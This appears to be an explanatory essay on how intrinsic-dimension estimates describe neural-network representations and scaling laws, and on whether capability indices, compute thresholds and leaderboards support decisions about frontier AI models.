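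At small radii, the participation ratio of the points in a ball agrees with the correlation dimension. A small enough ball on a smooth d-dimensional surface contains points that vary about equally in d directions, so their participation ratio is about d, as is the correlation dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues derive the agreement less simply, using an approximation that is exact only when the variances are equal.

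| Radius on the noisy circle | Correlation exponent | Local participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

The two measures differ at large radii because the correlation exponent depends on how many new pairs appear as r grows, while the participation ratio uses all the points within r. The way the local participation ratio changes with r also reflects the data's shape. For a circle, the ratio rises from 1 to 2 as the neighbourhood grows to include all the points. For a long, thin sheet, it falls from 2 towards 1, because small patches vary equally in both directions but the whole sheet varies mostly along its length.

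Recanatesi and colleagues consider the participation ratio more useful for high-dimensional data. With 50,000 points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the correlation exponent showed no plateau, while the participation ratio stayed constant. A low correlation exponent is also ambiguous because the data may be low-dimensional or the radius may be too large.

But small neighbourhoods contain few points, so the sample bias returns where the local measure should be most accurate. Chun and colleagues therefore applied their correction, which needs at least four points, within each neighbourhood. On noisy simulated data, the corrected estimate approached the true local dimension as the radius shrank, while the uncorrected estimate was too low and TwoNN's was much too high. On recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, the corrected estimate at small radii was also far below TwoNN's,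 but the true dimension of those data is unknown.

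## What do dimension estimates show about a network's internal representations?

Researchers feed several thousand images or passages of text into a network, record the representations at each layer and estimate their intrinsic dimension with neighbour-based estimators. In most networks the estimate rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones, although in nearly all common networks the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Many researchers treat the estimate's rise and fall as a guide to what the layers do.

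### The rise and fall

In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to several well-known image classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven ImageNet categories. The estimated dimension rose in the first layers and then fell to its lowest value near the output. Networks with a lower estimated dimension at the output tended to be more accurate.

Doimo repeated the analysis with 90,000 images on a ResNet with 152 layers. Before training, the estimate fell across the layers without rising, from 45 after the first layer to 18. The hump appeared within the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, so it results from training. Larger neighbourhoods gave lower estimates, and the highest estimates fell most, so the hump's height depends on the scale of measurement.

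Transformers can have a more complicated profile across layers. In 2023, Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues found an early peak, then a valley and, less consistently, a second peak. Doimo found two peaks in the largest version of Image GPT, which generates images pixel by pixel. The layer with the lowest estimate between the peaks was also the best for recognising what an image showed.

### An abstraction phase in language models?

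Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models with about 7 billion parameters each in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the representation of each passage's last token, the only one that can draw on the whole passage. These representations have 4,096 coordinates, but their estimated dimensions were only in the tens. In four of the models, the estimated dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

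Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first forms an abstract representation of the text. To test this, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the representations from each layer. Probes for sentence length became less accurate around the start of the peak. Within the peak, probes for swapped words and implausible sentences reached or came close to their best accuracy, and the accuracy of probes for sentiment and toxicity levelled off. When the researchers shuffled the words in the texts, the dimension estimates stayed low in every layer.

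Models whose dimension peak began earlier tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and text collection. The height of the peak was more weakly correlated with prediction (0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations are based on only five models, so one unusual model, such as the late-peaking OPT, could account for much of either.

The estimates come from Gride, which compares each point's distances to its kth and 2kth nearest neighbours. For each combination of model and text collection, Cheng and colleagues plotted the estimate against k, looked for a plateau by eye and used one value of k for all layers. The chosen values ranged from 16 to 128 for normal text. Halving or doubling k barely changed the estimates, and their profiles across layers kept the same shape.

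As with the recordings of spoken letters, this fourfold range in the number of neighbours covers only a narrow range of distances (an increase of about 7% if the dimension is 20). The profile could therefore look different at a much coarser or finer resolution.

Choosing k separately for each case might also have distorted the comparison with shuffled text, but this seems unlikely. Of the 15 comparisons, k was larger for the shuffled text than for the normal text in six, smaller in six and the same in three, so a consistent difference in resolution could not have produced the result.

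It is less certain what the peak means. Valeriani and colleagues found preliminary evidence that one language model processes meaning in the valley after the peak, as Doimo's result for Image GPT would suggest. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to method, because Valeriani's group averaged over all the tokens and used a different kind of probe. The effect of shuffling also depends on what the points represent. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii used a model's successive predictions within one text as the points, shuffled text had a higher dimension than normal text, not a lower one.

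### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that none of these profiles can track the true dimension. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Multiplication by a fixed matrix, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Composing Lipschitz functions gives another Lipschitz function, so a network built from these steps is Lipschitz too.

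A Lipschitz function cannot raise the dimension of a set. Suppose we cover the data with small pieces of width ε. If the data have dimension d, the number of pieces needed grows as ε^(−d) when ε shrinks. A layer with constant L turns each piece into one no wider than Lε, so the same number of pieces covers the output. In terms of the new width δ = Lε, that number is

(δ / L)^(−d) = L^d × δ^(−d)

The factor L^d can be very large, but it doesn't depend on δ, so the output's exponent is at most d. The exponent can be lower, for example if the layer multiplies one coordinate by zero. Schulte and Rügamer prove the result for two standard definitions of dimension.

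The main exception is self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The standard version is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but not over all possible inputs. Discontinuous steps, such as keeping only the k largest values, are also not Lipschitz. They probably don't explain a rise in the estimates, though, because they split the inputs into a finite number of regions, and the dimension cannot rise if the step is Lipschitz within each region.

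The estimates still rose when Schulte and Rügamer computed them separately for each image category in a 34-layer ResNet, so the rise also doesn't come from mixing separate shapes, such as one for cats and one for cars.

They conclude that the estimates do not track even relative changes in the true dimension. If the estimates were always too low by a similar proportion, they would still fall or stay level whenever the true dimension did, but they rise instead. They are right, but the theorem applies in the limit of infinitely small distances, and every estimate is made at a finite distance.

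If a layer stretches the width of a flat sheet 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide by a factor of 1,000, the sheet becomes a square. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the sheet's dimension is 2 before and after the stretch. The table shows the exponent at the distance where a randomly placed sample has one neighbour on average.

| Number of samples | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
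| 300 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With 300 samples, neighbouring samples are further apart than the sheet is wide, so the sheet looks like a line. After the layer stretches the sheet, it looks like a surface, and the estimate nearly doubles. The rise reflects a real change in the data's shape at that resolution, but the layer hasn't added a dimension.

The strict definition of dimension is uninformative for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts of finite length can be put in a numbered list, and so can the representations they produce. Any set of points that can be listed this way has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer therefore give the true dimension as zero in every layer of every language model. They don't extend this argument to images, because they regard the limited precision of a digital image as a technical approximation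 to light that varies continuously.

### What moves the estimate?

If the estimate does not follow the true dimension, something else must produce such similar profiles in different networks. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in three language models and found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts over the early layers. The ratios of these distances therefore moved towards 1, which produces a high dimension estimate.

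Suppose a point's 32nd nearest neighbour is at distance 10 and its 64th at distance 11. The Gride approximation divides ln 2 by the natural logarithm of the ratio of these distances, ln(11/10), which gives a dimension of about 7.3.

| Change | Distances | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 11 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Both grow by 10 | 20 and 21 | 1.05 | 14.2 |
| Both double | 20 and 22 | 1.10 | 7.3 |

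Schulte and Rügamer ruled out the number of coordinates as a cause, because it was the same in every layer of these models, and the average angle between representations, because it hardly changed. The representations became longer from layer to layer, in step with the neighbour distances, and the paper treats this growth as a likely driver. Growth can't be the whole explanation, because representations tended to become shorter in the older image networks in the study. Enlarging everything by the same factor also leaves the estimate unchanged, as the last row shows, so the neighbour distances must change unevenly.

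Their best candidate is how evenly the variance is spread over directions. They measured this by applying the entropy formula given earlier, with natural logarithms, to each principal direction's share of the total variance. This entropy is closely related to the effective rank mentioned earlier. For the thin sheet, nearly all the variance lies along its length, so the entropy is about 0.00001. After the layer stretches the sheet into a square, the two shares are equal and the entropy is 0.69. The entropy rises with the dimension estimate, and this rise in entropy doesn't contradict any theorem.

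Entropy and estimated dimension rose and fell in similar ways across the layers of the language models, image transformers and older image networks. This similarity does not show that the spread of variance causes the estimate to change. A stronger test would alter the spread in one layer, keep everything else fixed and check whether the estimate also changed.

Cheng and colleagues' findings largely hold under this reinterpretation. Their experiments with probes and shuffled text show that something changes at the peak, whatever the estimator measures there. But we can no longer infer from the peak's height how many independent features the model uses to represent a passage.

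### Links to alignment and accuracy

A dimension estimate can be useful if it predicts something else people care about. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the dimension of image models' representations with the models' accuracy on ImageNet, their alignment with each other and their alignment with the brain. Alignment between models is how well a linear formula predicts one model's representations from another's. For alignment with the brain, a similar formula uses a model's representations to predict brain scans of people looking at the same pictures.

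The main analysis applied the maximum likelihood estimator, with 100 neighbours, to versions of the image model ConvNeXt. Models with a lower estimated dimension were more accurate and aligned better with both the brain and the most accurate model. These relationships were weaker but still statistically significant in a group of 20 ConvNeXt models, 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs (a simpler design) and 3 image transformers.

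The correlations were strong when the estimate used few neighbours, but they weakened as the number grew and could change sign at large neighbourhoods. Two other estimators showed the same pattern. This may be because accurate models represent similar images in simple local shapes but spread different kinds of image over more directions. A low dimension would then go with higher accuracy when measured within a cluster and with lower accuracy when measured across clusters.

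A statement such as "better models have lower-dimensional representations" is therefore incomplete without the neighbour count and the number of images. When Yu and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random, the correlations weakened at the same neighbour counts. If the full set had 10,000 images, the 100th neighbour in a random tenth of them would be about as far away as the 1,000th in the full set. The correlations remained when they instead used the 1,000 nearest neighbours of a single image, which are close together.

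For the mixed group, the researchers chose the neighbour count separately for each outcome, guided by their ConvNeXt results: 50 for accuracy and for alignment between models, and 1,000 for alignment with the brain. Choosing the counts that had worked best before, on some of the same models, makes the later correlations look stronger than a fixed count would. A count of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that local structure is what matters. The main text reports a negative correlation between dimension and brain alignment, but the appendix describes it as positive for every person scanned, which may be a slip.

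Model size could explain part of the relationship between dimension and accuracy, much as release date explained part of the correlation between benchmarks. In one comparison, the logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of −0.76 with dimension and 0.95 with accuracy. If size were the only link between dimension and accuracy, their correlation would be about −0.72. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because their representations are locally simpler, but the same figures would appear if size affected dimension and accuracy separately. Comparing models of equal size, trained on the same amount of data, would help distinguish these explanations.

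The link between dimension and accuracy also fails within a single network. Doimo estimated the dimension of 895 image categories at the output of the 152-layer ResNet. The values ranged from 13 to 29 but had very little correlation with how accurately the network classified each category. Ansuini and colleagues' finding therefore holds between networks but is of little use for predicting which categories a given network will classify accurately.

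### Can the dimension of data explain scaling laws?

The most ambitious use of these estimates is to explain how quickly networks improve as they get larger. Under a neural scaling law, the loss above the minimum any network could reach falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that α is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data as the network represents them.

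The derivation treats the network as cutting the data into small cubes and fitting a linear function in each one.

1. In d dimensions, cubes with sides of length s number s^(−d). If each needs a fixed number of parameters, N grows as s^(−d).
2. A linear function misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
3. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. Since s is N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

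Halving the side of the cubes cuts the loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by 29% when d = 8 and by 5% when d = 53.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested this on data whose dimension they could control. They generated the data with random "teacher" networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate the teachers. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. Results from small image classifiers were also broadly supportive.

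The theory fit language models less well. Their exponent α of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the theory strictly predicts only that α is at least 4/d, because α can be higher if the data have a simple structure. For example, if the data split into independent parts, only the part with the highest dimension matters. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any measured dimension above 4/α is consistent with it. The gap is even harder to interpret because the estimators tend to give values that are too low in high dimensions.

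The number of neighbours used can also affect the estimate. Sharma and Kaplan report that different neighbour counts gave consistent dimensions in their networks, but in Doimo's ResNet and Yu and colleagues' models, the estimates fell as the neighbourhood grew. If an estimate drops from 20 to 15, the predicted exponent rises from 0.20 to 0.27, a large change for a scaling law. The estimate also depends on the layer. Sharma and Kaplan measured the last hidden layer, where the estimate is usually lowest, but they acknowledge that the relevant structure may never all be in one layer.

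The theory requires a dimension measured at finite resolution. If the data really filled a 53-dimensional cube, a billion cells would divide each side into only about 1.5 pieces, far from the limit of small distances. Under the strict definition, language models have dimension zero, which would make the predicted exponent infinite. For the thin sheet, α should be 4 until the pieces are shorter than 0.001, because a network can treat the sheet as a line until then. After that, the network must also divide the width, and α drops to 2. Sharma and Kaplan mention such a "pancake-like" shape as one reason a scaling law might eventually break down.

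Later work kept the link between dimension and scaling but changed the formula. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents to the dimension of the data when network size or data set size limits how finely the network can resolve the data. In its experiments, merging image categories into broader ones left the exponent for data set size unchanged, which is expected if the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the exponent comes from how quickly the variance falls from one principal direction to the next. The data can spread over very many directions and still have a low dimension by this measure, which equals a constant divided by α. The constant can depend on the details of the data's shape.

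*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of 2/d for model size, half of Sharma and Kaplan's value. It also predicts how the loss falls with more data. To test this prediction, the researchers trained language models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and children's stories, varying the amount of data about a thousandfold. They report that the dimension d predicts the observed exponents, but they measured d on representations of single tokens, before the model combines them into passages. Their d is therefore not the quantity Sharma and Kaplan measured.

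*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reverses the calculation and estimates the dimension as 2/α, where α is a published exponent. The estimated dimension of language therefore varies with the formula and with how researchers trained the models.

| How the dimension of language was obtained | Value |
|---|---|
| Measured in the models' layers by Sharma and Kaplan | at least 90 |
| 4/α, with the exponent of 0.076 from 2020 | 53 |
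| 2/α, with the same exponent | 26 |
| 2/α, with the exponent from the 2022 Chinchilla study | about 5.7 |

The 2020 study trained its large models on too little data, so they improved less with size. The Chinchilla study gave larger models more training data, and its figure is easier to interpret for that reason, according to the paper. The estimate fell by 20 dimensions between 2020 and 2022, but not because English changed. An exponent depends on the training method as well as the data, so a dimension calculated from it isn't a property of the data alone.

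### Is the estimate useful if it isn't the true dimension?

A dimension estimate can be valid as a description of how neighbour distances behave at a stated resolution. If a method cannot resolve the thin sheet's width, an estimate of 1.1 may describe the data at that resolution better than the correct answer of 2. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a good estimator's estimates should, at a minimum, never rise from layer to layer. That is sensible for a method that claims to find the true dimension, but a method that describes data at finite resolution ought to fail this test on the sheet.

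The estimate depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights tenfold without changing the output, as in the small network at the start, stretches the representation tenfold along one coordinate. This can change the estimated dimension, as stretching the sheet did, but it does not change the true dimension. A difference in profile between two networks may therefore reflect their weights rather than the functions they compute, and even a comparison between layers of one network depends on how each layer is scaled.

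A researcher should also choose the estimator, the neighbour count and the number of samples before looking at the outcome. Reporting the entropy of the variance alongside the dimension estimate would help. If the entropy predicts the outcome equally well, it is the simpler choice because it needs no neighbour count. Like the dimension estimate, though, it changes when one coordinate is stretched.

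Dimension estimates are so far best justified as a way to choose which layers to study further. The peaks in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found using general text coincided with the layers where sentiment and toxicity probes first came close to their full accuracy. Training a probe on every layer would identify those layers more directly, but it requires labelled examples, which a dimension estimate does not.

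## What decisions rest on single scores, and do the scores support them?

A researcher loses some time if a dimension estimate points to the wrong layer. Decisions based on capability scores have larger consequences, and each needs a particular kind of comparison.

| Decision | Score | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI begun to speed up its own development? | Anthropic's capability index | ratio of two rates, and the cause of any change |
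| Does a model fall under the strictest EU rules? | training compute | above or below a threshold |
| Which model should a buyer choose? | leaderboard rank | order, on the buyer's own tasks |
| Should a developer restrict a model that is good at hacking? | Epoch AI's cyber index | above or below a level of danger |

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners in April, introduced a way to measure that pace.

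Anthropic adapted Epoch's method to build its own index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Outsiders can't reproduce the values, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off a chart.

To compute the slope ratio, Anthropic plots index values against time only for its models that advanced the frontier. It picks a date at which the trend may have changed, fits one straight line before that date and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after that date as before it. Moving the index's zero point or changing its unit does not change the ratio, but changing the link function can.

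Anthropic tried three break dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether the pace had doubled depended on the chosen date.

Much of that spread comes from the time between the break and the newest model. Suppose progress was steady until the newest model, which came out some months ahead of the old trend. Then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the old trend) / (months since the break)

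In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

| Break | Months before Mythos Preview | Ratio from the formula | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| A year earlier | 12 | 1.4 | not reported |

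The formula only approximates Anthropic's fits, whose lines don't pass exactly through every point. But the same five-month lead can produce a ratio of 1.4 or 3.6, so reporting the lead is more informative.

### How much did the index count?

Anthropic intended the index as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI. It reasoned that if capabilities as a whole are not improving faster, AI is probably not speeding them up. But if AI doubled the pace of research while growth in computing power slowed, the two effects could cancel out and the index would not show AI's contribution. A scale that compresses gains at the top would also hide an acceleration, and most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely.

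In April the index showed an acceleration, so Anthropic could not use it to rule one out and had to rely on other evidence. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. One of 18 people surveyed thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

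The index also doesn't show what caused a bend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they attributed the gains to human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish the evidence. It also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend doesn't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research.

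Another argument started from technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Because research also needs computing power to test ideas, Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double overall progress, and that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

That margin may be too large. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the true productivity gain is closer to 1.6 times, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those two figures imply that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and that a sixfold gain would be enough to double it. Mythos Preview is below the threshold in both calculations, but only the one based on Todd's figures puts it close.

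### One model against two trends

According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's public index, which is on trend. But on Anthropic's index, it looked like six months of progress in two months.

The public-index figure comes from an analysis by Ramez Naam. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam had converted Anthropic's own values to Epoch's scale, so the figure is not an independent measurement. Todd had also heard that it was slightly too high because Anthropic had assigned the reference value of 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch had. That mistake would shift the model relative to Epoch's trend, but it can't change Anthropic's slope ratio because the shift is constant.

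Both readings of Mythos Preview can be right, because Epoch's trend follows the best models from any company, while Anthropic's follows only its own. If Anthropic's models had been five points behind the industry's best, a model five points above the company's trend would be exactly on the industry trend. Todd suggests this kind of catching up as one explanation. Another is that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not keep repeating.

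The mix of benchmarks may matter too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

### What the next models added

If the bend had started a faster trend, the next frontier model should have continued it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview. By then, Mythos Preview had an index value of 158.9. The three slopes below come from Anthropic's published fits.

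| Trend after Mythos Preview | Points a year | Predicted value for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, shifted up | 13.6 | 161.3 |
| Break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 163.9 |
| Break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 170.5 |

Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued after a single jump. The result is strong evidence against the steepest slope, but the interval still includes the value that the milder acceleration predicts. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. However, the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

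Anthropic uses the same index to rank its models, which is less demanding because only the order of the scores matters. It placed Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3, and carried over its earlier conclusion that the research threshold had not been crossed. But the estimate used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, and a model with a lower general score could still be better at research.

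Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5, from July, at 162.1, the highest score so far, but treated it as a non-frontier model because its lead over Mythos 5 was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Opus 5 gained 0.8 points in about six weeks, when the old trend would have given 1.7, so including it would have lowered the later slope rather than revealed an acceleration.

The two models nearly tied on the index but performed differently on a protein-design task. Anthropic asked each to plan a 24-hour campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a close relative of it. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. The index does not include this evidence, which comes from only three runs, but Anthropic used it when judging Opus 5 to be less capable than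 Mythos 5 of helping with novel biological weapons.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). This presumption requires no test of the model. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

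For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Act's count also includes compute used to fine-tune the model and to generate synthetic training data.

Lawmakers had practical reasons to choose compute. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, as the scaling laws describe. Developers must also plan how much compute they will use, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A benchmark score is available only after training, and it depends on the test harness, the choice of tests and whether test questions leaked into the training data.

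Training compute is a ratio measurement, but it measures an input, and a model trained with more compute is not necessarily more capable. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from training a larger model on more text. GPT-5 still scores more than 12 points higher on Epoch's index, so ranking the two models by compute gives the wrong order.

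GPT-5 is a counterexample to ranking models by compute, but not necessarily to the Act's threshold, since both models were probably above 10²⁵. A highly capable model that falls below the threshold is a bigger problem for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, about a third of the threshold. When R1 came out in January 2025, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding in DeepSeek's own tests.

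A fixed threshold also matches the Act's definition less well over time, because the definition refers to the most advanced models of the day. As training runs grow, more models cross 10²⁵ FLOP without being near the frontier, and better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer a question, and the amount used there made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

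The law provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Her objection is stronger where the threshold alone determines which models are regulated. A filter needs to miss few dangerous models and be easy to apply. R1 shows that a compute threshold can miss capable models, so the Commission's power to designate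 models below the threshold is essential.

### Choosing a model by its rank

Someone choosing a model needs to know which one will do best on their own work. A general leaderboard ranks models by overall score instead, and the ranks can exaggerate small differences. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists that model at 157 on the public index, in 30th place among 240 models. Two models at 156 are in 37th and 38th place, so a difference of one point here corresponds to seven or eight ranks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the uncertainty for one model is about four points either way.

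A model's rank can also fall without any change to the model. Opus 4.7 ranked third when Anthropic released it and has since dropped 27 places as other models joined the list.

The overall order also doesn't hold for every task. Opus 4.7 is one point ahead of a Google DeepMind model from February 2026 on the index, and it also leads on the hardest FrontierMath problems, by 32% to 27%. But the Google model leads on chess puzzles, by 51% to 41%. The index is useful for shortlisting models, but a buyer would learn more by running those models on a sample of real work.

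### When developers select for the score

A leaderboard becomes less informative when developers choose or tune models to do well on it. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

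Taking the best of many noisy ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes for each version, chance gives each rating a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of 27 identical versions would then score about 13 points too high on average, a small advantage equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons. LMArena replied that this kind of bias is small and fades as new votes arrive after release.

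New votes do not remove the effect if the versions differ in how well they please voters. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of 27 would be about 60 points above the average version, and nearly all of that lead would survive new votes. The rating would accurately measure the model's success with voters, but the developer would have selected the version only for that success, and the lead might not carry over to other work.

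Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation to the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second. When the downloadable version was added later, it ranked 32nd. A buyer who chose Maverick because of the first result would have been relying on the score of a model that Meta had not released.

Singh and colleagues also found that the large developers received far more of the Arena's data than others did. They trained a model on different amounts of this data, and with more of it the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an automatic judge and is not the live leaderboard. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about the Arena's ratings, but a developer with plenty of Arena data could still learn what its voters ask and prefer.

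Voters' preferences depend partly on presentation. In 2024, LMArena introduced an adjustment for length and formatting, which lowered the ranks of some small models and raised those of several larger ones. This adjustment helps buyers who care about content, but it can't correct for every aspect of presentation that wins votes.

### An index for one field

A decision about hacking risk needs a score for hacking, because models with similar general scores can differ greatly at it. Mythos Preview scored less than three points above Opus 4.8 on the general index. When Anthropic asked both to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 5 later scored slightly above Mythos 5 on the general index, but Anthropic found it weaker at cyber tasks, which it had not been deliberately trained for.

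Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

The index helped settle whether Mythos Preview was more capable than GPT-5.5, which single benchmarks had left unclear. Sceptics had pointed to tests on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, but several of those tests were too close to saturated to show a large difference. Some of the comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The released version scored higher than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder tests.

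A narrower index uses less data, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large gains on four groups of tests. Some of the benchmarks count only the first attempt, while others allow up to 16. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some of them. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 known flaws into attacks. Epoch AI set the maximum there at 65% because many of the flaws probably can't be exploited in that way, though any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

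Even "cyber" covers more than one ability. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so much of the rise may come from more searching. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

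The Cyber-ECI can support the claim that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals at exploiting flaws, but it can't establish that the model was too dangerous for general release, because no value on the index marks where serious harm becomes likely. Anthropic based its release decision on what the model did in tests, including finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

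### The case for a rough common number

Defenders of capability indices can reply that decision-makers would otherwise rely on whichever benchmarks a developer chooses to quote. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten, and its developer can accurately report only those wins. An average over all 20 would show that the models are nearly tied.

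An index with a fixed method also makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. Anthropic had described its slope ratio in April, so when Mythos 5 came out in June, readers could compare the new model with the earlier trend. Without a common number, the company could have emphasised the tests that showed the most improvement, or the least.

This argument is convincing when the alternative is selective quotation, because a rough number is good enough to expose a misleading list of wins. It gives less support to fine distinctions, such as one point on an index or one place on a leaderboard. It also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its index, so others can leave out a benchmark and refit the index. Anthropic includes the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is a selection. Most of these benchmarks are internal,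 so outsiders must trust that Anthropic did not choose them with the result in mind.
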